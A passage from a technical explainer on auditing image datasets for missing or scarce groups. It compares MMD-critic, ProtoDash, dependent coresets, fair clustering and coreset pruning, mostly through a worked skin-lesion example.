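| B | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.215 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

B is the more typical photograph, but it adds almost nothing to A, so MMD-critic chooses C.

This step-by-step search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best possible score, but only under strict conditions, which Jitkrittum (2017) lists in a talk on the paper. One is that the similarity between any two different photographs must be below roughly 1/*n*³ of a photograph's similarity to itself, where *n* is the number of photographs. For 20,000 photographs, that is about one part in 8 trillion. A kernel that narrow would treat every photograph as unlike every other, so all sets of the same size would get nearly the same score. The guarantee is therefore of little use for the wider kernels an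 auditor would want, although the search may still work well with them.

MMD-critic chooses criticisms using the witness function, which here is a photograph's average similarity to the dataset minus its average similarity to the exemplars. A large positive value means that the exemplars under-represent that kind of photograph relative to the dataset, and a large negative value means that they over-represent it. MMD-critic selects for large values of either sign. Williamson and Henderson keep only the largest positive values, which suits an audit better because the auditor is looking for what the exemplars leave out.

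The photographs with the most extreme values may all show the same oddity, so MMD-critic adds a term that rewards variety. For two criticisms with a similarity of *s*, the term is ln(1 − *s*²), which is about −2.3 for *s* = 0.95 and −0.1 for *s* = 0.30. Witness values can't exceed 1 with this kernel, so the method would not choose a near-copy of its first criticism, however extreme its value.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on photographs of dog breeds from ImageNet. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. In another test, they classified new handwritten digits by giving each one the label of the most similar exemplar. MMD-critic did as well as k-medoids or better, and its first few exemplars were especially useful.

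These tests don't show that criticisms are better than the unusual images other methods would find. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, objected that the criticisms looked like the output of outlier detection and that the paper didn't compare MMD-critic with any outlier-detection method.

### What people notice in a set of pictures

Kim and colleagues also ran a small study with four men. Each man answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. Each question showed six kinds of one animal, such as red fox and kit fox, and a new photograph to assign to one of them. Guessing would be right one time in six. The participants saw the animals in four types of display. One had 100 photographs of each kind of animal, and the other three were smaller and equal in size.

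| Display | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exemplars and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 points | 1.37 |
| Exemplars only | 75% | 41 points | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% | 38 points | 1.31 |
| 100 photographs of each kind | 56% | 33 points | 1.86 |

Participants did no better with 100 photographs of each kind than with a small random sample, and they took longer. Exemplars seemed to help, but four participants (three, according to slides by Kim and colleagues) are too few to establish this. The benefit of adding criticisms is even less certain because the results varied widely. Another NIPS reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well, and the study could not rule this out.

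The participants had to learn what each kind of fox looks like, whereas an auditor has to notice that a kind is scarce or missing. Later studies suggest that people are bad at noticing this.

In three experiments for *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar showed 769 people the training faces for a prototype system that recognises emotions. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the experiments. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. The third used all of these displays, their opposites and a balanced one, and recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants.

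Most participants noticed no bias in any of the experiments. They became suspicious mainly when the system made more mistakes on Black faces. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, especially when all the unhappy faces were Black. The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, so some participants may have noticed that every face was white but not concluded that the system would be unfair. An auditor who gives exemplars to reviewers should therefore ask them directly which patients are missing.

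Experts can also struggle to see how collections differ. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) tested whether 20 machine-learning researchers could tell which of three large web collections each of 100 images came from. They could browse labelled training images from all three with no time limit. On average they were right 45.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 84.7% for a neural network. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the others. Some of the clues they mentioned were useful, such as the white backgrounds common in one collection, but others, such as the presence of people, applied to all three. The study suggests that even unlimited browsing is a poor substitute for a test, though it doesn't show that people would miss every difference between collections, because placing a single image is harder than comparing two whole sets.

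People also misjudge proportions, usually by overestimating small groups. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* describes experiments in which 45% of the faces were Black and participants put the share at over 50%. When a minority made up 25% of the faces, participants overestimated it more if those faces were Black than if they were white. Psychologists disagree about why. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, dispute that knowledge of society plays a part, and note that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones.

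For an audit, the direction of the error matters more than its cause, because someone who looks at 50 exemplars, two of which show dark skin, may think that the dataset has more dark skin than it does. Labelling the exemplars by skin tone and counting them would take a few minutes and prevent this. None of the later studies used exemplars chosen by an algorithm, and participants in the fox study were not asked about shortages, so there is little direct evidence that a coreset helps people notice a shortage.

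### What weights add

MMD-critic gives every exemplar the same weight. With 20 exemplars, each stands for 5% of the dataset, so a 4% group can appear only as 0% or 5%. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each exemplar its own non-negative weight. If the kernel were 1 for two photographs of the same group and 0 for any other pair, one exemplar of dark skin and one of lighter skin would get weights of exactly 0.04 and 0.96. Real kernels don't separate groups this cleanly, but a larger weight still means that an exemplar represents more of the data.

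ProtoDash repeats two steps. It gives every candidate a score,

average similarity to the dataset − weighted similarity to the exemplars chosen so far,

and adds the candidate with the highest score. Then it recalculates the weights of all the exemplars to make the MMD as small as possible. The score is the witness function with weights, so each new exemplar is the photograph that the summary currently neglects most.

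With the photographs from the earlier example, ProtoDash also starts with A, and the best weight for A alone is 0.60. The score for B is then 0.59 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.02, and for C it is 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.32. ProtoDash adds C and sets the weights to 0.49 for A and 0.35 for C. The weights don't have to add up to 1, but dividing each by their total gives 58% and 42%, which are easier to read.

Allowing unequal weights also removes the strict condition on similarities. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove a guarantee for any valid kernel whose similarity matrix is positive definite, though it is weaker than the 63% guarantee and depends on the kernel.

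ProtoDash can also choose exemplars from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They chose 200 exemplars from a pool of 1,500 images to represent a target set of 5,420, and raised the share of one digit in the target from about 10% to 100%. They measured how well the exemplars classified the target images. K-medoids did slightly better than ProtoDash when the digits were equally common, but ProtoDash did much better as the one digit's share grew. When the target contained only that digit, ProtoDash chose almost only images of it and gave them all the weight. The exemplars from k-medoids and the standard MMD-critic did not depend on the target.

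The researchers also tried choosing exemplars at random and then calculating the best weights for them. This worked worse than ProtoDash, so optimal weights can't make up for a poor choice of exemplars.

An auditor could use ProtoDash to choose exemplars from the skin dataset that represent the clinic's patients. Photographs of dark skin should then carry about 20% of the weight rather than 4%. If the clinic sees a condition that nothing in the dataset resembles, no choice of exemplars can represent it. The clinic's photographs of that condition would keep high witness values however many exemplars ProtoDash added, and the auditor could find them among the criticisms.

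### Why separate summaries are hard to compare

Summarising the dataset and the clinic's photographs separately and then comparing the summaries can mislead, as Williamson and Henderson show. They drew two random sets of 250 photographs of female students from US high-school yearbooks of the 1990s, and chose a weighted MMD coreset for each from the same pool of 15,367 photographs. The two coresets had no exemplar in common, although both sets came from the same decade.

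Chance differences between the two sets are enough to cause this. Many photographs in the pool would make almost equally good exemplars, so a slight change in the data can change which ones are chosen. Someone comparing the summaries has to judge whether unfamiliar faces are similar, for dozens of faces with different weights.

Williamson and Henderson also summarised two sets of 250 from the 2000s. Both had the same most heavily weighted exemplar as one of the 1990s sets, but this exemplar did not appear in the summary of the other 1990s set. A reader could easily have concluded that the 1990s set that shared this exemplar was closer to the 2000s than to its own decade.

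### Shared exemplars with separate weights

Williamson and Henderson solve this with a dependent coreset, in which all the datasets share one set of exemplars but each dataset has its own weights. The reader can then compare the weights of the same face across datasets instead of comparing different faces.

The algorithm needs the datasets, a pool of candidate photographs and a threshold ε². It builds the shared set as follows:

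1. For each candidate and each dataset, it calculates the weight that would bring the summary closest to that dataset. The existing weights shrink in proportion, so that they still add up to 1.
2. It works out how well each candidate would improve the fit, adding up the results over the datasets that the summary does not yet fit closely enough.
3. It adds the best candidate to the shared set and updates the weights for every dataset.
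4. It stops when the squared MMD between each dataset and its weighted exemplars is no more than ε².

The weight in the first step has a simple formula, which is why the algorithm is fast. If *u* is the candidate, its best weight in a dataset is

λ = (*f*(*u*) − average of *f* over the current exemplars) / (squared distance between *u* and the current summary),

where *f* is the witness function for that dataset, the average uses the current weights, and the distance is between mean embeddings. A candidate for which λ would be negative is no use to that dataset.

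Suppose the first exemplar shows lighter skin, and the kernel again gives 1 within a group and 0 between groups. For the skin dataset, *f* is 0.04 for a photograph of dark skin and 0.96 − 1 = −0.04 for the exemplar. These values differ by 0.08, and the squared distance between the two photographs is 2, so the new photograph gets a weight of 0.08/2 = 0.04. For the clinic, the same calculation gives 0.40/2 = 0.20.

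The auditor can then divide each exemplar's weight in the clinic's summary by its weight in the dataset's. The ratio is 0.20/0.04 = 5 for dark skin and 0.80/0.96 = 0.83 for lighter skin. Exemplars with high ratios represent groups that are more common in the clinic than in the dataset. The weights themselves also matter, because weights of 0.005 and 0.001 give the same ratio of 5 but concern a much smaller share of the clinic's patients.

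The second step gives each dataset equal weight, so a sample of 400 photographs from the clinic would influence the choice of exemplars as much as the 20,000 in the dataset. This prevents a large dataset from outweighing a small one, but a small group within a dataset can still be outweighed by the rest of it.

The threshold also determines how small a difference the summary can show. Williamson and Henderson mostly used an ε² of 0.01. With a separation of 0.5 between dark and lighter skin, the squared MMD between the skin dataset and the clinic is 0.0064, so an auditor looking for that shortage would need a lower threshold and more exemplars.

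*LatentDiff* (2026) addresses the similar problem of finding the "missing modes" of each of two datasets, meaning concepts that appear reliably in one but are absent or under-represented in the other. It describes these concepts in words, whereas readers of a dependent coreset have to work out what each exemplar represents.

### Yearbooks and handwritten digits

When Williamson and Henderson built one dependent coreset for the four sets of 250 yearbook photographs, the two sets from each decade had similar weights, as they should. Exemplars with more weight in the 2000s tended to have straight hair, and those with more weight in the 1990s tended to have wavy hair or a fringe. Many exemplars had about the same weight in both decades. The researchers described the hair from looking at the pictures and did not check their descriptions against labels.

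They then divided all 15,367 photographs by decade into 12 datasets, from the 1900s (35 photographs) to the 2010s. The algorithm chose exemplars without using the dates, but an exemplar's weight usually peaked around the decade the photograph was taken. This is good evidence that the weights reflect real differences between the datasets.

The method also pulled the weighted average date of the exemplars for every decade towards the middle decades, the 1940s and 1950s. Williamson and Henderson attribute this bias to representing all the decades with the same exemplars. In an audit, a similar bias could make two datasets look more alike than they are.

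They compared their algorithm with a slower version of it that recalculated all the weights after each step, and with a version of ProtoDash adapted to several datasets. With the same number of exemplars, all three matched the 12 decades about equally well, but within an hour on a laptop, the adapted ProtoDash could not reach a threshold of 0.01 and the slower version could not reach 0.005.

Williamson and Henderson used handwritten digits to test whether a dependent coreset could warn of a model's mistakes. They divided the US Postal Service (USPS) training images into two sets, one with more low digits and one with more high digits. They took the exemplars from the second set and the USPS test images, and used an ε² of 0.005. When they added up the weights by digit, the totals mirrored the true label counts in each set, although the algorithm had not used labels to choose the exemplars.

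They trained three classifiers on the first set and checked them on the 21 exemplars whose weight was more than twice as large in the second set as in the first. They also chose 20 criticisms, which are images from the second set that the coreset represented badly.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the first set | Accuracy on the second set | Mistakes on 21 exemplars | Mistakes on 20 criticisms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
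| Neural network | 99.98% | 85% | 2 | 7 |
| Random forest (100 decision trees) | 100% | 71% | 3 | 6 |
| Decision tree | 96% | 59% | 9 | 9 |

Ranking the classifiers by their performance on the exemplars gave the correct order, with the decision tree last. The classifiers had the most trouble with 8s and 9s, the least common digits in the first set. On exemplars that mainly represented the first set, the decision tree made two mistakes and the others made none, even though none of those images were in the training data.

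The exemplars were a poor guide to the size of the problem. The random forest got 14% of them wrong but 29% of the second set. Its result on the exemplars differed from the neural network's by only one exemplar, and the order of the two was reversed on the criticisms. Williamson and Henderson acknowledge that a coreset can't put a limit on a classifier's error rate, and that theirs gave no conclusive evidence about which of the two better classifiers would do best. A coreset is useful for showing which kinds of image to test. The skin model's developers could use a few exemplars with high ratios to decide which patients to photograph next, but they would need many more photographs of those patients to measure how often the model fails.

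### Comparing larger collections

A summary of one dataset can't establish that something is absent from it. *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison* (Van Noord, 2023) gives the example of PASS, a collection of about 1.4 million images whose makers tried to leave out people. If a summary of PASS contains no people, they may be missing from the dataset or only from the summary. If a joint summary of PASS and ImageNet finds people in ImageNet but not in PASS, it is much safer to conclude that PASS lacks them.

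Van Noord's method, ProtoSim, trains part of a neural network on all the datasets together to find up to 8,192 visual concepts. It assigns each part of an image to the nearest concept, then counts how often each concept occurs in each dataset. A concept belongs to one dataset if more than 95% of its occurrences are there. Concepts are points in the network's embedding space, not real photographs, so the reader sees a few images that contain each one.

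The concepts that showed people occurred almost entirely in ImageNet. The few exceptions in PASS included a man photographed from behind on a beach, a faded Polaroid of a person and some nude statues, which the makers of PASS had not caught. Apart from people, the comparison also showed that PASS had many more landscapes and ImageNet more pictures of single objects.

ProtoSim worked best when it started from a network trained on ImageNet, one of the two datasets being compared. Van Noord saw no sign that this affected the concepts but recommends further investigation. The same concern applies to auditing the skin dataset with a network trained mostly on lighter skin, because the network may not have learned to distinguish the features that vary among darker-skinned patients.

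## What exemplar summaries show and what they miss

Exemplars are useful in an audit mainly because they can reveal groups that nobody thought to count. They are much weaker evidence that a group is absent, because the algorithm that selects them can match a dataset closely, by its own measure, without choosing any photographs from a small group.

### What exemplars show well

The yearbook collection that Williamson and Henderson summarised had no labels for hairstyle. But by comparing the exemplars' weights across decades, a reader can see formal styles in the early 20th century, waved hair mid-century, and longer, straighter hair after that. Someone who hadn't thought to check hairstyle could then label it in a few hundred photographs and count each style.

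Exemplars also show features in combination. Suppose one exemplar in a joint summary of the skin dataset and the clinic's photographs shows a lesion on the sole of a dark-skinned foot, with a weight of 0.2% in the dataset and 2% at the clinic. Counting skin tones and body parts separately might not have revealed this combination. The auditor now has a specific group to count and a hint that it is more common at the clinic.

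The reader still has to work out which feature of an exemplar explains its weight. Most of the oldest yearbook exemplars had high weights only in the 1900s and 1910s. Williamson and Henderson attribute this to the period's distinctive photography and hair, but the weights can't separate the effects of the two. Similarly, the foot might have a high weight at the clinic because of the clinic's camera.

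### How a summary can leave out a whole group

Williamson and Henderson's algorithm stops when the MMD between each dataset and its weighted exemplars is no more than a threshold ε. Suppose it has chosen only photographs of lighter skin. As before, let *p* be the share of the dataset that shows dark skin and *D* the separation between the two groups. The dataset is then a distance *p* × *D* from its own lighter-skinned photographs, because the two collections' shares of dark skin differ by *p*. The exemplars also represent the lighter-skinned photographs imperfectly, at some distance *e*. A direct route is never longer than a detour, which gives

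MMD(dataset, exemplars) ≤ *e* + *p* × *D*.

If the right-hand side is no more than ε, the summary passes, even though nobody in it has dark skin.

In the skin dataset, with a *D* of 0.5, the second term is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. At Williamson and Henderson's usual threshold (ε² = 0.01, so ε = 0.1), a summary without any dark skin would pass if its error on lighter skin was at most 0.08. The table gives the largest share of the data that a summary could omit in this way and still pass.

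| Separation *D* | No error on the majority | Error of 0.05 on the majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.41 (the maximum) | 7.1% | 3.5% |

The bound shows only that a group can disappear. The algorithm adds whichever photograph improves the fit most, and that could be one of dark skin. But even an idealised kernel that separates the groups perfectly, equalling 1 within a group and 0 between groups, can leave dark skin out. With this kernel, a single exemplar of lighter skin has a squared MMD of 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032, which is already below 0.01, so the algorithm would stop after one photograph.

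A stricter threshold makes an omission less likely but requires many more exemplars. To get below 0.02, ε² would have to be under 0.0004. For *m* photographs drawn at random, the squared MMD averages about (1 − average similarity)/*m*. If the average similarity is 0.60, a threshold of 0.01 requires 40 photographs and a threshold of 0.0004 requires 1,000. Fewer are needed if they are well chosen, but the summary may still be too long to study. Even with the stricter threshold, the summary could omit dark skin if the algorithm found lighter-skinned photographs with similar embeddings, such as dimly lit ones.

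Summarising the dataset together with the clinic's photographs gives some protection, because the algorithm has to fit both. Dark skin appears in 20% of the clinic's photographs, so with the idealised kernel, a single exemplar of lighter skin would leave a squared MMD of 0.08 for the clinic. The algorithm would have to add a photograph of dark skin, which would get its correct weight of 4% in the dataset. With a *D* of 0.5, the clinic's term is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1, right at the threshold, so the protection is barely enough. The protection fails for malignant lesions on dark skin if they make up only 1% of the clinic's photographs, because their term can't exceed 0.014.

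The overall distance also doesn't show how badly a summary represents the smaller group. A summary whose mean embedding matched the skin dataset's exactly would be 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 from the lighter-skinned photographs but 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48 from the dark-skinned ones. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for dataset distillation, which replaces a training set with a few synthetic images. They show that a group's distance from the overall average is at most the sum of its distances from the other groups, each multiplied by that other group's share of the data. They propose aiming for an average that weights every group equally. In the skin example, that would put both groups 0.25 away, but the developers would need to know which photographs belong to which group.

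### How many random photographs to look at

A random sample can also miss a group, but the auditor can calculate how likely that is without knowing anything about the embedding. The chance that *n* random photographs include none from a group with share *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 13% for 50 photographs and a 4% group. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one member, the auditor needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

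photographs, rounded up.

| Group in the skin dataset | Share | Photographs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark skin | 4% | 74 |
| Dark skin, among malignant lesions only | 1% | 299 |
| Malignant lesions on dark skin, among all photographs | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The second and third rows concern the same 40 photographs, so looking through malignant photographs only takes a fifth of the work.

These numbers are roughly 3/*p*. Conversely, if 300 random photographs include nobody from a group, the auditor can be 95% confident that the group's share is below about 1%. The auditor can't draw this kind of conclusion from 300 exemplars, because the algorithm did not choose them at random.

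A single photograph is easy to overlook, and one example shows little about how a group varies. The auditor would need a random sample of about 230 photographs for a 95% chance of getting at least five that show dark skin. Exemplars can be a more efficient way to see what a group looks like, since they avoid near-copies. They are best used alongside a random sample that someone has labelled and counted.

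### When weights can stand for shares

It is natural to read an exemplar's weight as the share of the dataset that looks like it. The mathematics supports this only in part. Let *f* be a function that assigns a number to each photograph. An MMD summary guarantees that

|average of *f* over the dataset − weighted average of *f* over the exemplars| ≤ ‖*f*‖ × MMD.

The norm ‖*f*‖ is small if *f* changes little between photographs that the kernel treats as similar. If the kernel can't express *f*, there is no guarantee.

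The total weight of the dark-skinned exemplars is the weighted average of a function that equals 1 for dark skin and 0 for lighter skin. With a Gaussian kernel, the guarantee covers only smooth functions, and this function jumps from 0 to 1. A smooth function could approximate it well if the two groups formed well-separated clusters, because it could rise from 0 to 1 in the empty space between them, but skin tones don't leave such a gap.

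Even with a suitable function, the margin can be wide. The function averages 1 over the dark-skinned photographs and 0 over the others, and those two sets are a distance *D* apart. Applying the guarantee to them gives 1 ≤ ‖*f*‖ × *D*, so the norm is at least 1/*D*. If *D* is 0.5, the norm is at least 2, and at a threshold of 0.1 the margin is at least 20 percentage points. A group with a 4% share could then have any weight from 0 to 24% and still satisfy the guarantee. With the idealised kernel, the margin is about 7 points.

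Weights can be more accurate than guaranteed, as they were in Williamson and Henderson's test with handwritten digits. But none of the ten classes in that test was as rare as the smallest groups in the skin dataset. An auditor can treat a large difference in weight as a reason to count a group, but should get the group's share from labels or a random sample.

A model's accuracy can also change abruptly between similar inputs, since a classifier may be right about one photograph and wrong about a nearly identical one. So even a weighted coreset can't put a limit on a classifier's error rate.

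### Groups that no threshold will reveal

If a group is missing from both collections, their summaries will not reveal its absence. Suppose people with albinism avoid the clinic and are also absent from the skin dataset. A comparison would show no difference between the collections for this group, and no exemplar or criticism could represent it. An auditor checking counts against a list of expected groups would find the gap, because the count for people with albinism would be zero.

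The candidate photographs impose a similar limit, because exemplars taken only from the dataset can't show a condition that occurs only at the clinic. If the condition is common and looks different enough, the algorithm keeps adding exemplars without reaching its threshold, which warns the auditor. There may be no such warning for a rarer condition. For example, if it made up 5% of the clinic's photographs and had a separation of 1, its term in the bound would be 0.05, and the summary could still pass at a threshold of 0.1. Drawing candidates from both collections removes this limit, although the condition may still be too rare to be chosen.

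If an embedding ignores an attribute, that attribute has a separation of zero, so exemplars can miss a group whatever its share. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on how embeddings treat minorities. The researchers ranked training examples by their distance from the centre of their class in a network's embeddings, and checked whether examples with unusual combinations of features ranked highest. In a test on car images in which the type of car usually goes with a particular kind of nearby object, the ranking scored 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random ranking. Further training of the network raised the score only to 6.8%.

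Distance from the centre was more informative on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, but it was close to useless on two other collections of real images and comments. These results show that an auditor can't expect a minority's photographs to stand out just because they are rare. The embeddings may still contain the information, because two groups can be the same distance from a centre in different directions, and MMD would detect that difference.

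Criticisms, which are meant to show what the exemplars leave out, can also miss a small group. Suppose the exemplars represent lighter skin perfectly and include no dark skin. If the two groups are equally varied and *D* is 0.5, photographs from the same group are on average 0.125 more similar than photographs from different groups. A typical photograph of dark skin then has a witness value of 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.005. In a summary that just meets the threshold, other photographs can have values of up to 0.1. If the exemplars slightly under-represent close-ups or hairy skin, the first 20 criticisms might all show those.

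Other criticisms may be noise, such as blurred or badly cropped photographs. Methods that rank examples by difficulty have a related problem, since mislabelled examples and examples too strange to be useful also score highly. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest 3% often helped when they selected very small training sets. Discarding criticisms automatically could remove examples from a neglected group, so it is safer to look up each criticism's nearest neighbours in the full dataset. If they share its unusual feature, there may be a group to count, but the photograph is probably just odd if they have nothing in common with it.

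### Splitting the data or reserving places

Summarising each group separately makes even tiny groups visible. Only 35 of the 15,367 yearbook photographs (0.23%) are from the 1900s. In a single summary of the whole collection, that decade's share times its separation could be at most 0.0032, so its photographs could easily be left out. Splitting the collection by decade made the algorithm represent those 35 photographs as closely as the 2,826 from the 1980s.

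This worked because every yearbook had a date. To do the same for dark skin, the auditor would need the missing labels, and with those labels could count the group directly. Splitting is still useful after the count, to see what the 40 malignant lesions on dark skin look like and whether, for instance, nearly all are on people's backs. Splitting by an attribute that is recorded, such as malignancy, helps only a little. Dark skin makes up 1% of the malignant photographs, and its term in the bound is still only 0.005.

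Fair summarisation instead fixes the number of exemplars from each group. *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2019) builds on k-center, which tries to minimise the largest distance between any photograph and its nearest exemplar. The standard algorithm begins with an arbitrary photograph and keeps adding the one farthest from those already chosen. A group's share of the data doesn't affect the result, so six photographs that are far from all the others have as much influence as 6,000 would, and so does a single damaged image.

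Ignoring shares doesn't make the summary balanced. Kleindessner and colleagues applied the standard algorithm to photographs of seven female and seven male doctors. In the summaries they show, three or all four of the four exemplars are women. Their fair version works as follows for two groups:

1. It runs the standard algorithm for the total number of exemplars.
2. If one group has too many, it replaces some of that group's exemplars with nearby photographs from the other group.
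3. If that isn't enough, it chooses again among the photographs whose exemplars it could not replace, and fills any remaining places from the other group.

The result always has the requested number from each group. For two groups, the largest distance from any photograph to its nearest exemplar is at most five times the smallest achievable with those numbers. For *m* groups, the factor is 3 × 2^(*m* − 1) − 1, which is 11 for three groups and 47 for five. These are worst-case limits, and Kleindessner and colleagues never found a factor above 8, even when they tried to construct difficult examples. In their simulations it stayed below 2.7. *Fair Clustering for Data Summarization* (2024) gives a factor of 3 for a related problem in which each group needs a minimum number of exemplars, and shows that this is the best possible under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

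None of these guarantees shows how common a group is. A summary of the skin dataset with ten exemplars of dark skin and ten of lighter skin would look balanced, even though one group has 800 photographs and the other 19,200. An auditor who gives reviewers a fair summary should print each group's size beside its exemplars so that the shortage is visible.

### Coresets as smaller training sets

Developers also use coresets to train models on less data, a practice often called pruning. After pruning, an audit's counts from the full dataset no longer describe what the model learns from. If the skin model's developers kept a random tenth of their photographs, the share of dark skin would stay at about 4%, but only about four malignant lesions on dark skin would remain.

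Most pruning methods score each example, usually with a preliminary model, and keep those that seem most useful. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found that one such method, Dynamic Uncertainty, removed entire classes when it cut CIFAR-100 to a tenth of its size. It tended to remove more from the classes that were hardest to recognise. Its average accuracy was still among the best of the methods they tested, so checking the average alone would not have revealed these losses.

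Vysogorets and colleagues propose keeping a fraction of each class proportional to a preliminary model's error rate on that class, and choosing at random within the class. When they removed half of CIFAR-100, one network's accuracy on its worst class rose from 35.8% with the full dataset to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. For example, developers might have photographs of 16,000 benign and 4,000 malignant skin lesions and want to keep 10,000. If a preliminary model misclassified 5% of the benign lesions and 20% of the malignant ones, they would need 5,000 photographs of each. Since they have only 4,000 malignant ones, they would keep all of those and 6,000 benign ones.

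| Photographs of dark skin | Full dataset | Random half | Half chosen by class errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Benign | 760 | 380 | 285 |
| Total | 800 | 400 | 325 |
| Share of the dataset | 4% | 4% | 3.25% |

The rule would keep every malignant lesion on dark skin but lower the overall share of photographs showing dark skin, because 95% of those photographs are benign. The quotas are set by class, so a group within a class benefits only by chance. Vysogorets and colleagues improved results on the worst-off group in Waterbirds, but they mostly tested classes and call for more work on groups.

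Dharmasiri and colleagues studied groups directly, using ten datasets in which a feature is misleadingly correlated with the class. One of their scores, EL2N, measures how far a preliminary model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. The table shows accuracy on the worst-off group after they used each of four methods to choose which 40% of the data to keep. MetaShift contains images with misleading backgrounds, and the CelebA task is to recognise hair colour.

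| Dataset | Random | Highest EL2N (hardest) | Lowest EL2N (easiest) | Equal numbers from each group, where possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CelebA hair | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

In Waterbirds, images of waterbirds on land are hard to classify, so keeping only the easy examples removes that minority group. The result on CelebA was the opposite, so a developer who does not know the groups can't tell in advance which case applies.

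Very small training sets are riskier. Keeping the easiest examples often gave good average accuracy but left out minorities, and keeping the hardest often made the model worse for everyone. Keeping equal numbers from each group did not always prevent these problems. When Dharmasiri and colleagues did this, choosing the hardest examples within each group was no better for the worst-off group than choosing at random, and sometimes worse.

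Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 selection methods and saw the same collapse in overall accuracy. With 5% of CIFAR-10, a version of EL2N that scores examples after one round of training reached 15.0%, while the worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.5%. With 5% of a set of retinal scans, random selection came within a point of training on all the data, and EL2N fell to 27.7%. Methods that try to match the data's distribution did well on small subsets. But once Liu and Han counted the time spent choosing examples, either random selection or training on all the data did best at all 16 budgets they tested on two datasets. They did not measure accuracy for groups within classes, so their results can't show whether matching the distribution protects minorities, though the omission bound suggests that it may not.

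Some methods choose a new subset in every round of training, so an example left out once may return later. Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, argue that earlier methods of this kind neglect the worst-off groups. Their method selects more examples from classes with larger total errors and, within each class, favours examples the model currently gets wrong. It caps each example's error score so that mislabelled images don't dominate. They report better accuracy on the worst-off group than seven other methods at every level of pruning. Like DRoP, the method sets quotas by class, so a hidden subgroup benefits only if its examples are difficult for the model.

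Moslemi and colleagues trained models on synthetic images instead of real ones. For each class, they measured the largest difference between groups in how often a model recognised it, and reported the largest of these gaps. On UTKFace, a collection of faces, the gap was 43.6 points after training on the full data and 54.2 after training on ten synthetic images per class made by a standard distillation method. Giving the groups equal weight reduced the gap to 38.3 points, though accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 83.3% for the full data. They conclude that distillation amplifies any bias in the original data, but on BFFHQ, another set of faces, the gap was smaller with the same standard method (44.8 points) than with the full data (64.0).

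If group labels are available, developers can balance the coreset itself. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) recommends this and, when a minority has too few examples, adds altered copies. A skin coreset of 1,000 photographs, with equal numbers for each combination of skin tone and diagnosis, would need 250 photographs of malignant lesions on dark skin. Developers with only 40 would need about six versions of each. Rotating or recolouring a photograph may help a network learn, but the coreset would still show only 40 real lesions. An auditor should repeat the count after any pruning, and count original photographs and patients separately from copies.

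### Which method answers which question

The table compares four checks: counts of one attribute at a time, a random sample labelled by people, a distribution test such as MMD, and a set of exemplars. In the third column, *n* is the number of photographs in the sample.

| Question | Counts of single attributes | Labelled random sample | Distribution test | Exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
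| What share of the data belongs to a known group? | Exact, if the labels are complete and correct | An estimate with a margin of error | No answer | A rough hint from the weights |
| Is a known combination of attributes scarce? | No answer without joint counts | Yes, if the sample is large enough | No answer | May suggest it |
| Do two datasets differ in a way nobody has named? | No answer | Only if a labeller notices | Yes, if the difference in share times the separation is large enough | May suggest it, subject to the threshold |
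| What does the difference look like? | Only the recorded attribute | Partly, for common groups | No answer | Yes, though a person has to interpret it |
| If a group doesn't appear, how common could it still be? | Absent, if the labels are complete and correct | Up to about 3/*n* of the data, with 95% confidence | Depends on its separation from the rest | No firm limit in practice |
| Is a group missing from both the dataset and the reference sample? | Yes, if it is on the list of categories | Probably, if labellers look for it in both | No answer | No answer |

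## Judging whether a shortfall will harm performance

When a group is scarce in the training data, the harm to the model's performance on that group varies widely. Networks trained on X-rays did worse on whichever sex was scarce, but in most of Ceccon and colleagues' comparisons, removing a whole group made no significant difference. To predict the effect, an auditor needs to know how quickly the error on the group falls as more examples of it are added, which usually means training at least a small model.

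### A formula for a group's error

In *Representation Matters*, Esther Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

error ≈ σ² × *n*_g^(−*p*) + τ² × *n*^(−*q*) + δ,

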